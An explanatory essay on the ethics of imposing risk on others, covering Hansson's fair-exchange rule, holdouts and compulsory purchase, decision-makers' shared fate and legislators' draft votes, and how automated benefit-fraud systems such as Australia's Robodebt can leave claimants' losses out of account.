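Judging by each person's prospects might explain why societies spend much more per life on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing accidents. Each miner is likely to die without help, while an accident prevention scheme reduces a small risk for many people. Hansson finds this preference hard to defend, because the suffering seems the same in both cases. He mentions the possible defence that people have special duties to those they can identify. If so, people whom nobody can identify in advance have a weaker claim as well as no voice.

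### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm could be and still violate someone's rights. Hansson thinks theories of rights have no good answer. If every risk violated a right, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town. If only risks above some level did, the theory would need a reason for choosing that level. Nozick pointed out that a tradition that forbids stealing even a pin sets no minimum size for harms that are certain to occur.

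Requiring actual consent doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who drove a car or heated a house with coal would need permission from everyone in town. Hansson calls the result a "society of stalemates".

He proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that certain reasons can override it. A larger benefit to the person exposed can override the right, but a larger benefit to other people can't. Requiring each separate risk to bring the person exposed a larger benefit would again stop all traffic, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's journey. She does gain from a system in which everyone, including her, may drive. The risks that people exchange can also be of different kinds. A family may live near a factory whose products it never uses and buy the products of another factory near someone else's home.

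A system of risk-taking that benefits everyone exposed can still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class of workers faces nearly all the danger and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows a risk only if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Officials then have to justify exposing her in particular, and showing that the risk is worth taking overall isn't enough.

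The displaced household's loss is certain, but Hansson's rule still applies because a certain loss is a risk with a probability of 100%. The household gives up its home and gets no water from the reservoir. It uses roads and power lines built on land that other people had to give up, but few of its fellow citizens have lost anything comparable to a home. Without compensation, the reservoir almost certainly fails Hansson's rule.

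If the household is compensated, the answer depends on what counts as an advantage. The household is better off than it would be in a country with no public works, but it may be worse off than in one that builds the same reservoirs and gives displaced people a share of the gains. The part of Hansson's rule that most needs specifying is the word "equitable", and he calls the rule preliminary and says it needs further specification.

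*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists the rule as one of nine rival criteria. Another allows a risk to the extent that someone can reverse, repair or compensate for its effects. That criterion would count heavily against flooding a valley, because money is the only remedy left afterwards.

### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Hermansson and Hansson's three-party model is meant to help officials notice such problems before they decide. It distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make the decision, and includes seven questions about how these groups are related. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) sets out all seven and applies the model to nuclear safety. The answers below, for the reservoir, assume that the city council makes the decision.

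| Question | Answer for the reservoir |
|---|---|
| How far do the people exposed benefit? | Hardly at all. The water goes to the city. |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Each of 2,000 households loses £10,000, and each of 100,000 gains £300. Most theories other than utilitarianism would call this unfair. |
| Could compensation or redistribution make it less unfair? | Yes. Payments of £200 from each city household would cover the losses and leave each £100 better off. |
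| How far do the people exposed decide? | Not at all, unless the council gives them a vote, a veto or a hearing that could change the plan. |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | Only if officials tell them the water level, the timetable and what they will receive, and have studied how displaced families fare. |
| Are there people exposed who cannot be informed or included? | Yes. They include infants and the people who may have to leave their homes below the dam in 60 years, many of whom have not been born. |
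| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes. The councillors and their voters get the water. |

The first three questions concern gains and losses, and a cost-benefit analysis that accurately shows who gains and who loses would be enough to answer most of them. The other four concern voice, information and conflicts of interest, and their answers would be the same whether the net gain were £10 million or £100 million. They also suggest practical changes, such as having an independent inspector decide instead of the council, or having someone speak for the future households.

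People can have several roles. A shopkeeper in the valley may lose her house but earn a lot from the construction workers. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, therefore first sorts people into roles and looks for problematic combinations, then weighs risks and benefits for each individual. The displaced household has one such combination, because it is exposed to the risk but neither benefits nor decides. The councillors have another, since they benefit and decide without being exposed.

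The model doesn't determine what is fair, which depends on the moral theory officials apply. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand recommend looking at people's basic capabilities, meaning what they can do with what they have. Under that approach, a family that can no longer grow its own food has suffered a kind of loss that cheaper water for someone else does not offset.

Officials who are unsure which theory is right could give each one a probability, score the reservoir under each and take the weighted average. Van de Poel rejects this, partly because the theories have no common scale. He also argues that no moral reasons could justify such an average. A displaced family could hardly be expected to accept that it must move because utilitarianism had a 60% probability. He proposes that decision-makers weigh the considerations together until their judgements and principles fit, which is less precise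 but gives the family reasons it can dispute.

### The holdout problem

A right to refuse would settle the matter for the household, but it would also let one landowner stop a hospital from being built. Suppose the hospital needs fifty plots, and forty-nine owners have sold but the last one refuses. Patients the hospital would have saved will die, and they have no say in his refusal.

An owner who refuses to sell may sincerely want to keep his property, or he may be waiting for a better offer. In the reservoir example, if 1,999 households have agreed to leave for £10,000 each, the city has committed £19.99 million of the £30 million that the water is worth to it. The last household could demand up to £10.01 million, about a thousand times its loss. Every household therefore has a reason to be the last to agree, and a reservoir that could have left everyone better off may never get built.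 Railton describes the same problem with a railway whose dust and fumes would drift onto private land. If landowners' rights were absolute, one of them could wait until the others had agreed and then ask for far more than the harm he would suffer.

One reply is that the landowner would have consented to a law on compulsory purchase if he hadn't known whose land the government would take (Rawls's veil of ignorance is a way to imagine such a choice). Railton considers a similar defence of the compensation test, that rational people want the average position in society to be as good as possible and so would agree to any project that passes it. But he points out that this defence assumes that gains and losses fall at random, as does the argument that they even out over many projects.

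Hansson adds that people who apply different rules to risky choices would disagree with each other. In the reservoir lottery, someone who goes by the average outcome would accept because the expected gain is £98, but someone who goes by the worst outcome would refuse because of the 2% chance of losing £10,000.

People who would have agreed to a cost still haven't agreed to it. Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A hypothetical contract can still show that a rule is fair, and it may be the best guide available for people who can't answer, such as an unconscious patient or someone not yet born. But it is a poor substitute for asking a family that officials could easily visit.

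A different reply is to give the landowner a fair procedure instead of a veto. He would learn about the plan in time to propose another site, challenge the figures and appeal to someone who doesn't benefit from the hospital. He may still lose, but he will have had a real chance to influence the decision. Penz, Drydyk and Bose take this position on displacement. The procedure has to be fair in practice, though, and the one at Capel Celyn wasn't. A veto would have forced Liverpool to look elsewhere, as the Yavapai's refusal forced the American government to do. Gasper reports that the anthropologist Chris de Wet doubts officials can find such alternatives often enough to offer much comfort.

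Governments usually solve the holdout problem by compulsory purchase. In a version Railton describes for people who take property rights very seriously, the government goes ahead without permission and then compensates everyone it has harmed. Someone other than the owner measures the harm, so nobody can use an inflated price as a veto. The government also has to count the cost of identifying and paying the victims. The strategic landowner has little to complain about, since he gets back everything he lost.

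Railton doubts that full compensation should satisfy strict believers in property rights, and Nozick saw a further problem with it. If compensation only restores what each displaced household had, the city keeps the whole £10 million gain. Parties who bargain freely usually share such a gain. An equal split would give each displaced household £12,500 on top of compensation and still leave each city household £50 better off. A payment above the household's loss therefore seems fairer than one that only covers it.

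The evidence from dams also gives reason to doubt that people will be fully compensated. According to Gasper, the resettlement researcher Thayer Scudder found that compensation was sufficient in only eight of 44 cases and that displaced people shared in the net gains in only three. De Wet thinks officials often could not compensate people adequately even if they wanted to, because eviction is so disruptive and resettlement so hard to control. He still accepts projects for the greater public good, even without assurance that the victims will be protected.

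For some risks, nobody can identify the victims. Hansson imagines a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About fifteen will fall ill instead of ten, but no doctor can tell which five the chemical made ill. A government could pay all fifteen patients something, or pay all 1,000 people in advance, but it can't pay only the five harmed by the chemical.

Compulsory purchase with generous payment and a fair procedure seems justified when a landowner is waiting for a higher price. It is harder to justify when a family wouldn't leave for any sum, because no payment could fully compensate them. Taking their home may still be justified if lives depend on building a hospital on that site and no other site will do, but a slightly shorter drive to work would not be a good enough reason.

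### Is it wrong in itself to give people no voice?

Suppose the government pays the household more than £10,000 on time and chooses the valley for good reasons, but never holds a hearing. A hearing wouldn't have changed the decision. A utilitarian would object only if skipping it had bad effects. Hansson's rule might be satisfied too, because it requires an equitable system but doesn't require that the people exposed help to design it. For Nozick, taking the land without permission is wrong in itself, but it wrongs only landowners.

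Scanlon's answer is less direct. He thinks people have reasons to want a choice beyond the better results it may bring. Someone who is never asked may reasonably feel that others see her as incompetent or unimportant. A hearing would burden each city household very little, so the displaced household could reasonably reject a principle that let officials skip the hearing. But a veto over the reservoir would burden the city much more, so it doesn't follow that the household could insist on one.

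Maheshwari and Nyholm make the clearest case that imposing a risk on someone can be wrong in itself. They draw on republican political theory, in which people are unfree if they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person never harms them. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The master could change his mind at any time, and the man could do nothing about it. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this condition domination and argue that unchecked power to expose others to risk is a form of it.

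Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss the case of cleaners early in the Covid pandemic. In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them into rooms used by infected people without warning them. Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. A cleaner in a similar position at Citigroup never caught the virus, but said she would not have gone to work if she had known. A later cost-benefit analysis would include no infection in her case. Maheshwari and Nyholm would say she was still wronged, because other people decided what risks she would run and she could neither refuse nor object.

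Other philosophers give different reasons why imposing such risks is wrong. Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling their own exposure to risk. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on someone, like laying traps in her path, leaves her fewer safe options and so less autonomy. Maria Paola Ferretti also points to the lost options, but treats them as a loss of freedom.

These views differ when officials choose a village as the site of a reservoir they never build. If shops refuse the villagers credit, as they did at Yacyretá, or farmers stop planting trees, Ferretti can say the villagers have lost options. If the plan stays secret and nobody changes anything, the loss L is zero. On the domination account, the villagers are still wronged, so W is not zero, if officials could flood the valley whenever they liked.

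W is unlikely to be very large in that case, since most people would much rather live under a secret plan than lose their homes. Still, the account explains why a voice has to come with some power. Officials who consult the villagers but are free to ignore them are still in the position of the kind master. A court that can stop the project would change this, and so would a vote that officials have to respect. Neither gives each household a veto, so the holdout problem doesn't defeat the account.

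Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the same idea to AI systems, where people without a say depend on those who make the decisions. They argue that the decision-makers' ethical responsibilities keep this dependence from becoming domination. That seems too optimistic if nobody can enforce those responsibilities, because a conscientious developer could change its mind, just as the kind master could.

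People not yet born raise a harder problem for the account. Everyone alive has power over them, and they can't vote, sue or protest. If unchecked power is always a wrong, every generation wrongs the next by existing before it. It seems more sensible to say that the living do wrong only when they fail to set up checks they could have put in place, such as a representative with the power to delay a project.

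## Does it matter whether decision-makers share the fate of those affected?

The councillors in the reservoir example get water for their voters and lose nothing themselves, while 2,000 households lose their homes. Besides giving those households a voice, one could expose the councillors to part of the loss. There are four reasons to think this would help. People who stand to lose from a bad decision have an incentive to avoid it, and they may learn more about the harm it does. It seems unfair to impose a risk on others without taking any of it oneself. And when people willingly accept a risk, that is some evidence that they really think it is small.

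These reasons don't always apply together. A councillor who lost her home to a reservoir years ago knows what it is like but has nothing more to lose from the next one. A councillor who secretly buys a house in the valley has an incentive to protect it, but her purchase gives others no evidence of what she believes.

### How much of the loss must a decision-maker bear?

People tend to take more risk when someone else bears the loss, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose an act yields a gain of 10 but has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 20, so the act leaves society 10 worse off on average. The decision-maker receives half the gain and bears 1% of any loss. She gains 5 and has an expected loss of 0.2, so she goes ahead. If she bore half of any loss, her expected loss would be 10, and she would not go ahead.

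In general, if G is the gain, H the harm and p the probability of the harm:

society gains on average if G > p × H

she gains on average if her share of the gain × G > her share of the loss × p × H

The two conditions agree for every possible act only if her share of the gain equals her share of the loss. In this example, bearing slightly more than a quarter of the loss would stop her. But with 26% of the loss, she would still go ahead with an act that had a 1.5% chance of the same disaster, although society could expect to lose 5 from it. Too much exposure also distorts her decisions. If she took half the gain and bore the entire loss, she would refuse an act with a 0.8% chance of disaster, from which society could expect to gain 2.

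She also can't lose more than she has (and an AI system has nothing to lose). If she owns 100, her expected loss is at most 2, so she goes ahead whatever share of the damage she legally owes. When a disaster would cost more than the people responsible own, no fine can make the shares equal.

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) propose a moral rule that anyone whose action might harm others, however unlikely the harm, must also be exposed to some damage. They call the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Read literally, it permits the act in the example, because someone who bears 1% of the loss is exposed to some damage. They probably want more exposure than that, since they also say the risk should be serious enough to deter.

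Under the code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, written about 3,800 years ago, a builder faced death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. A builder knows more about a house than its owner or an inspector does, and can save money on the foundations, where nobody will look. The penalty gives him a reason to build them properly even if nobody checks. The penalty doesn't have to match the harm in kind. One argument in the Talmud for reading "an eye for an eye" as monetary compensation is that a blind man could otherwise blind people with impunity. A councillor who lives far from any valley could likewise be made to pay money for harm to people who live in one.

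Rare disasters are especially easy to hide. Suppose the woman in the example repeats the act every year, keeps half the gain, and loses only her job when disaster strikes. She has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, and her record will then look excellent. On Taleb and Sandis's model, the number of good years she can expect before the disaster is

probability of a good year ÷ probability of a bad year = 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49

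At 5 a year, she can expect to earn 245. If she cuts the probability of disaster to 1% but triples the loss to 3,000, society's expected loss doubles from 10 a year to 20, while she can expect 99 good years and earnings of 495. Nobody works for 99 years, but she would also expect to earn more over a shorter career. Her earnings depend on how often disaster strikes and not on how bad it is, so she gains by making disasters rarer even if that makes them larger.

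Taleb and Sandis think many corporate managers are in this position. They estimate that American stock market investors ended up with up to $2 trillion less between 2000 and 2010 than if they had kept their money in cash. Managers were paid more than $400 billion over the same period and did not have to return their bonuses.

Exposure can also remove people who don't respond to incentives. A reckless driver eventually has a crash that takes him off the road, and a bad forecaster who bets his own money goes bankrupt. Removal is much less useful when a council builds a reservoir, because flooding the wrong valley does irreversible harm before voters can remove the council.

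Decision-makers who feel shame also bear some of the consequences of their decisions, which is one reason Taleb and Sandis prefer local decisions to central ones. A mayor may meet the people she has harmed, but "spreadsheets do not make people feel shame." The officials who removed the payroll check from the Child Benefit scheme were unlikely ever to meet Sharna Vincent.

### How legislators with draft-age sons voted

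Taleb and Sandis endorse the campaigner Ralph Nader's proposal that people who vote for war should subject themselves or their relatives to the draft. In the twentieth century, some members of the US Congress were already in roughly this position because they had sons who could be drafted. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) tests whether having such sons affected how members voted on conscription during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War.

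An early draft by McGuirk and colleagues describes data on 3,693 legislators and their 9,210 children. The final analysis covers 2,287 legislators, who cast 26,373 votes on 140 measures that the researchers could classify as for or against conscription. The main test compares legislators who had a son of draft age with those who had a daughter of that age. Chance determines whether a child is a boy or a girl, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike.

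Legislators voted for conscription 58% of the time on average. Having a draft-age son lowered their support by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons voted like other legislators.

The comparison with daughters has a weakness. McGuirk and colleagues included children up to four years below the minimum draft age, since they might reach it before the war ended. Among legislators whose children had already reached it, the gap between those with sons and those with daughters was only about 2 to 5 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers think sons-in-law explain this, because a 22-year-old daughter may have a husband whom the army can draft, while a 15-year-old almost certainly doesn't.

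This is plausible, but another test avoids the problem. Among legislators with one son, those whose son was just over the maximum draft age were 18.8 points more likely to support conscription than those whose son was just under it. Legislators with one daughter showed no such difference at that age.

The same legislators also became more likely to support conscription once their sons were too old to be drafted. They were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the draft a year after their youngest son passed the maximum draft age than a year before, compared with legislators whose youngest daughter passed the same age.

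The recovery helps to separate incentives from knowledge. A father who learned about the horrors of war because his son might have to fight would still know about them a year later, so his opposition should have lasted. McGuirk told Tufts Now that a politician's ideology was unlikely to change so quickly, whereas their personal stake in war certainly did. Perhaps people also think less about the horrors of war once their family is no longer at risk, but self-interest is the simpler explanation.

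The risk to legislators' sons was quite small. A man registered for the draft had about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, and families with influence could often keep their sons out of combat. By one count, 26 legislators' sons served during the Vietnam War. Yet having a draft-age son changed a legislator's votes about as much as belonging to the president's party did. Belonging to the president's party raised support for conscription by 11 points.

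Supporters of conscription won 88 of the 103 votes in the main comparison. They would have lost 30 of those 88 if every legislator had voted as those with draft-age sons did. These 30 include a 1970 vote on effectively ending the draft and a 1971 vote on withdrawing from Southeast Asia. The number is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that nothing else would have changed, including the bills themselves.

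It is less clear that Congress would have made better decisions. A legislator whose son may die for the country's security bears much of the harm but gets only a tiny part of the benefit. McGuirk and colleagues acknowledge that such legislators may give too little weight to the benefits of conscription. During the First World War, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election, which suggests that their voters disagreed with them.

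In August 1941, the House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend draftees' service by eighteen months. If a few more members had had draft-age sons, the United States might have begun sending much of its army home shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Does exposure teach decision-makers about the harm?

Knowledge seems to have mattered less than incentives in the draft votes, but members of Congress had probably heard a great deal about what war does to young men. Decision-makers can more easily overlook everyday burdens they don't carry themselves.

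In the 1990s, India began to reserve a third of village council head positions for women. Officials chose the councils at random, so Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo could compare 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan in a 2004 study. They found that councils led by women invested more in drinking water, which women complained about more often than men did. Voters in those villages were no different from voters elsewhere, so McGuirk and colleagues cite the study as evidence that politicians do more than follow the typical voter.

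Women in these villages usually fetch the water, so a woman who heads the council knows from experience how far away the well is. She also gains if the council builds a nearer one, so the study doesn't show whether knowledge or incentive produced the result. The distinction would matter to anyone trying to get the same result without reserving positions for women, because a man could learn about the well by asking women or by carrying water for a week, but he wouldn't gain as much from a new one.

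Psychologists have studied a related question by having people choose between a safe option and a risky one, either for themselves or for somebody else. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference in how much risk people took. If people cared less about other people's losses than their own, they might have taken more risks when choosing for others.

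The average combines differences in opposite directions. People took more risks for others than for themselves in personal matters, such as asking someone out, and fewer in medical ones. With money, they took more risks for others when the researchers described the options as gains, and fewer when the researchers described them as losses.

One explanation is that emotions influence a decision less when its results fall on someone else. People tend to be too cautious with their own gains and to gamble to avoid their own losses, so deciding for someone else may correct both tendencies. If so, shared fate can make decisions worse. The American Medical Association has rules against doctors treating themselves, their close friends or their families, presumably because caring too much about an outcome can impair judgement.

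Professionals may take similar risks for others as for themselves. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four experiments in Norway with 1,337 participants, including financial advisers and managers in local government and a hospital. They made hypothetical choices about pensions, layoffs or salaries, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. Their risk-taking did not differ consistently between the two, although in all four experiments people took more risks when the scenario described losses instead of gains. Because the choices were hypothetical, the participants faced no real consequences.

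People may behave differently if they have to answer for the result. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, in which participants took more risk for other people than for themselves. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the participants accountable. Accountability can also make people too cautious. Doctors in one study chose more conservative treatments for their patients than for themselves because they feared legal consequences.

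A personal relationship might have a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes a meta-analysis that found people more cautious when they had a reciprocal relationship with the person they were choosing for. But this finding is based on only six results, and the difference from results without such a relationship could be due to chance.

These experiments give little reason to think that people are generally reckless with others. They are not a good test of moral hazard, though, because the decision-maker who escapes the loss usually doesn't get the gain either. The woman in the worked example goes ahead because she keeps half the gain, and she could do so even if she cares about other people as much as most of us do.

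### Is it fairer if decision-makers are exposed?

In April 1917, as the House debated the draft for the First World War, Representative Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed making members of Congress subject to it. Frank Clark of Florida supported him, saying it would be cowardly to "send young boys to do the fighting, while our precious hides are exempt". The House rejected the amendment by 130 votes to 86.

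Clark's complaint was about fairness, since a few hundred politicians, many of them past fighting age, would have added little to the army. Taleb and Sandis find the same idea in the golden rule and in Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. They object mainly to people who keep the benefits of a risk and pass the harm to someone else.

They also reject bad luck as an excuse. Someone who knows that an action ends in tragedy one time in a thousand can't do it thousands of times and then argue that it was probably safe each time. By the same reasoning, HMRC couldn't call its wrongful suspensions bad luck, because it had expected some.

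Fairness is a stronger reason for exposing decision-makers to a harm when their exposure could spare someone else. An army needs a certain number of soldiers, so if a congressman's son goes, somebody else's son may be able to stay at home. But if the council floods the valley for a reservoir anyway, demolishing a councillor's house only adds another loss and doesn't give any villager her home back. The councillor would do more for fairness by helping to pay the villagers' compensation.

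Some people would still say that officials wrong the villagers more if they impose a loss they would never accept themselves, because this treats the villagers as less important. In the earlier notation, W would be larger and L would stay the same. But the officials could avoid this extra wrong by accepting the same rule for their own homes, even if they never lost them.

### What does willing exposure prove?

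Taleb and Sandis want cooks to taste their own food and helicopter mechanics to take random flights in the machines they maintain. A mechanic who has skipped an inspection will look for an excuse to stay on the ground. For the same reason, they would ask a forecaster what investments he owns instead of what he thinks will happen. They allow sensible exceptions, since a healthy scientist shouldn't have to take the cancer drug she has developed.

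Sharing a risk is evidence of sincerity only if the person could have refused. If the law forces all mechanics to fly on the planes they repair, passengers can't tell from a mechanic's presence whether he trusts the plane, although mechanics still have an incentive to repair them well. An employer who wants both the evidence and the incentive could make the flights compulsory but let mechanics resign without penalty, and then see who resigns.

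Sincere people can also be wrong. In 1990, when many British cattle had BSE, or "mad cow disease", the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe, which he presumably believed. Six years later, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people.

### The veil of ignorance as an imagined shared fate

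Some decision-makers can't share the fate of the people they affect. Few of today's councillors will be alive in 60 years, when the households below the dam have to move. A councillor can still ask what she would choose if she might belong to one of those households.

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both based theories of justice on a choice made by someone who cares only about her own interests but doesn't know who she will be. Rawls called this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. Like shared fate, it gives her a selfish reason to consider everyone's interests, although her exposure to the consequences is imaginary.

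Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that the chooser should assume an equal chance of being each person, and therefore pick whatever makes average wellbeing highest. The average household gains £98 in the reservoir lottery, but Harsanyi's chooser would not necessarily accept the reservoir without compensation, because that average measures money rather than wellbeing.

Suppose every household lives on £15,000 a year, and a displaced household takes its whole £10,000 loss in a single year. With the Treasury's ε of 1.3, the loss is as bad as losing about £19,500 would be if every pound mattered as much as the first. The £300 gain is worth about £296 on the same scale. The chooser has a 100 in 102 chance of the gain and a 2 in 102 chance of the loss:

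(100/102 × £296) − (2/102 × £19,500) ≈ −£92

She would reject the reservoir. With full compensation she would accept it, since nobody would lose.

Rawls thought the chooser should not rely on probabilities, because she would be settling the terms of her whole life and could not go back on them. In his view, she should choose the principles that make the worst position as good as possible. In the reservoir case, this would rule out displacement without compensation even if only one household had to move, whereas Harsanyi's chooser would accept it because her chance of being in that household would be so small.

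In 1975, Harsanyi objected that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. This doesn't refute Rawls, who didn't intend his rule for everyday choices. But it is a reason not to apply the rule to every public project, since nearly all carry a small risk of killing somebody.

The veil offers people who aren't yet born more than real exposure can, because a chooser can imagine that she doesn't know which generation she belongs to. But it doesn't change real incentives. A councillor may imagine a displaced family in a pleasant new house, with no debts and its old neighbours next door. Even if she imagines the family's life accurately, she still knows that her own house won't be flooded.

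A council could make the uncertainty partly real by setting the compensation before choosing a valley, as long as the councillors' homes were on some of the possible sites. The councillors would then have a selfish reason to make the payments generous.

### When shared fate doesn't protect other people

A decision-maker who bears her full share of the loss may still misjudge the risk. Suppose the woman in the worked example takes half the gain and bears half the loss, but believes the chance of disaster is 0.5% when it is really 2%. She expects to lose 2.5 and gain 5, so she goes ahead. Taleb and Sandis concede that overconfident chief executives may similarly invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result.

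Some decision-makers judge the odds correctly but like to gamble. A captain who sails into a storm for the thrill of it shares the danger with his passengers, but they didn't agree to it, and his willingness to drown is no comfort to them. The same objection applies to AI developers who would suffer along with everyone else in a disaster they caused. Shared fate gives such people a reason to be careful without entitling them to decide for others.

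Even with a careful decision-maker, equal exposure can affect people very unequally. Suppose a councillor who lives on £60,000 a year and a valley household that lives on £15,000 each lose £10,000 in one year. With ε at 1.3, and ignoring savings and differences in family size, the household's loss is more than ten times as bad. The councillor would have to lose about £47,000 to suffer as much. If she judges what is bearable by her own £10,000 loss, sharing the loss may even make her underestimate the harm to the household.

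Rich people may also escape a burden that officially falls on everyone. McGuirk and colleagues report an estimate that only about a quarter of eligible men in privileged groups served during the Vietnam War, either as draftees or as volunteers motivated by the draft. People in these groups can support such a burden while expecting their own families to avoid it.

Exposed decision-makers may also protect their own group by shifting harm to other people. In 1940, Congress had to decide which ages to draft. A newspaper reported at the time that drafting 800,000 men would take one registrant in 13 if the draft covered ages 21 to 31, but one in 23 if it covered ages 21 to 45. A legislator with a 22-year-old son could therefore cut his son's risk by more than 40% by voting to include older men. McGuirk and colleagues left legislators in this position out of their analysis of votes on the age limits,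 because a wider age range could also keep the son eligible for longer.

The Indian councils show a milder form of the same problem. In Rajasthan, where men complained about roads more often than women did, councils led by women invested less in roads. This may have been a fair correction if men had neglected the wells for years, but villagers who needed a road still had to wait.

A councillor who lives in the valley could save her home by persuading the council either to cancel the reservoir or to flood the next valley instead. The second is probably easier, because the city still gets its water. The people in the next valley would then have been safer if she had lived somewhere else.

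## What changes when an AI system makes the decision?

A councillor whose own house is in the valley has a reason to think about what losing a home is like. An AI system has no home to lose, so when it scores benefit claims, it takes a claimant's loss into account only if its builders include that loss in its objective, the quantity they design it to maximize or minimize. Claimants need standing in the objective, much as villagers need standing in a cost-benefit analysis.

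### How a claimant's loss drops out of the calculation

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to estimate the probability p that a claim is fraudulent, and stops payment on every claim it flags. Flagging an honest claim costs W, and missing a fraudulent one costs M. On average, flagging a claim therefore costs (1 − p) × W, and letting it through costs p × M. The agency should flag the claim when the second figure is larger, which means when

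p > W ÷ (W + M)

Suppose a missed fraud costs £1,000 and a wrong flag wastes £50 of the agency's staff time. If the agency counts only these costs, it flags every claim with a probability of fraud above about 5%. But a wrong flag may also cost the claimant £5,000 in debt, missed rent and distress. If the agency counts that too, it flags only claims above about 83%, even though the model and its accuracy haven't changed.

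If 10,000 claims each have a 10% probability of fraud, an agency that counts only staff time as a cost will flag them all. It stops 1,000 frauds worth a total of £1 million and spends £450,000 on 9,000 wrong flags. The agency records a gain of £550,000, while the 9,000 honest claimants lose a total of £45 million.

The costs affect the result even if nobody writes them down. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, describes Koray Karaca's distinction between cost-sensitive training, in which the modeller gives different mistakes different weights, and cost-insensitive training, in which all mistakes count the same. Here, cost-insensitive training would mean flagging any claim that was more likely than not to be fraudulent, as if a wrong flag cost £1,000, when the claimant would lose five times as much.

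The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the more serious a mistake would be, the surer scientists must be before they accept a hypothesis. Silk applies this to software that detects cancer. Missing a tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, so the software should flag a possible tumour on fairly weak evidence. Both mistakes harm the patient, so a hospital that cares about her has to weigh one against the other. In the benefits example, one mistake harms the agency and the other mostly harms the claimant, and the agency sets the threshold.

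An officer who handles claims by hand may spare a claimant because he can see how a suspension would harm her, even if his instructions don't mention the harm. An automated system will do so only if somebody designed it to. It is easy to exaggerate this difference, though, since HMRC says its staff made every decision to suspend Child Benefit.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple automation, not AI. Its central step was a division by 26, and it didn't learn from data or estimate probabilities.

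The Department of Human Services began using a system in 2015 to find people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they hadn't under-reported. If they didn't prove it, the department demanded part of the benefits back.

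Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. The system spreads her earnings evenly over the whole year and calculates that she had A$1,000 a fortnight in those six months, so she is treated as having hidden it. This calculation is right only for people with steady earnings, which people who claim benefits for part of a year often don't have.

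*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and some took their own lives.

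Anyone who received a letter could object, but the department made this hard. It looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips that were five years old. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes others who could not reply because of disability or distress. The department had markers on file to protect vulnerable people from the scheme, but these often lapsed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that officials generally stop recovering a debt while somebody disputes it.

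People who reached a tribunal often won. In 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and in 114 it accepted the averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. But there was only one such decision for about every 800 people with a debt. A successful appeal helped the person who brought it, but officials ignored the tribunal's warnings and kept averaging other people's incomes.

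The official watchdog, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, didn't stop the scheme either, and better software would not have prevented the failures involved. In 2014, government lawyers had advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the proposal for ministers, and that another, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during an investigation in 2017. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it continued until 2019.

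In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had wrongly collected, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Victims received about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), people who had not registered by 6 March 2026 get nothing from this second settlement, so victims who had not answered the first debt letter could lose out again if they did not respond to the notice.

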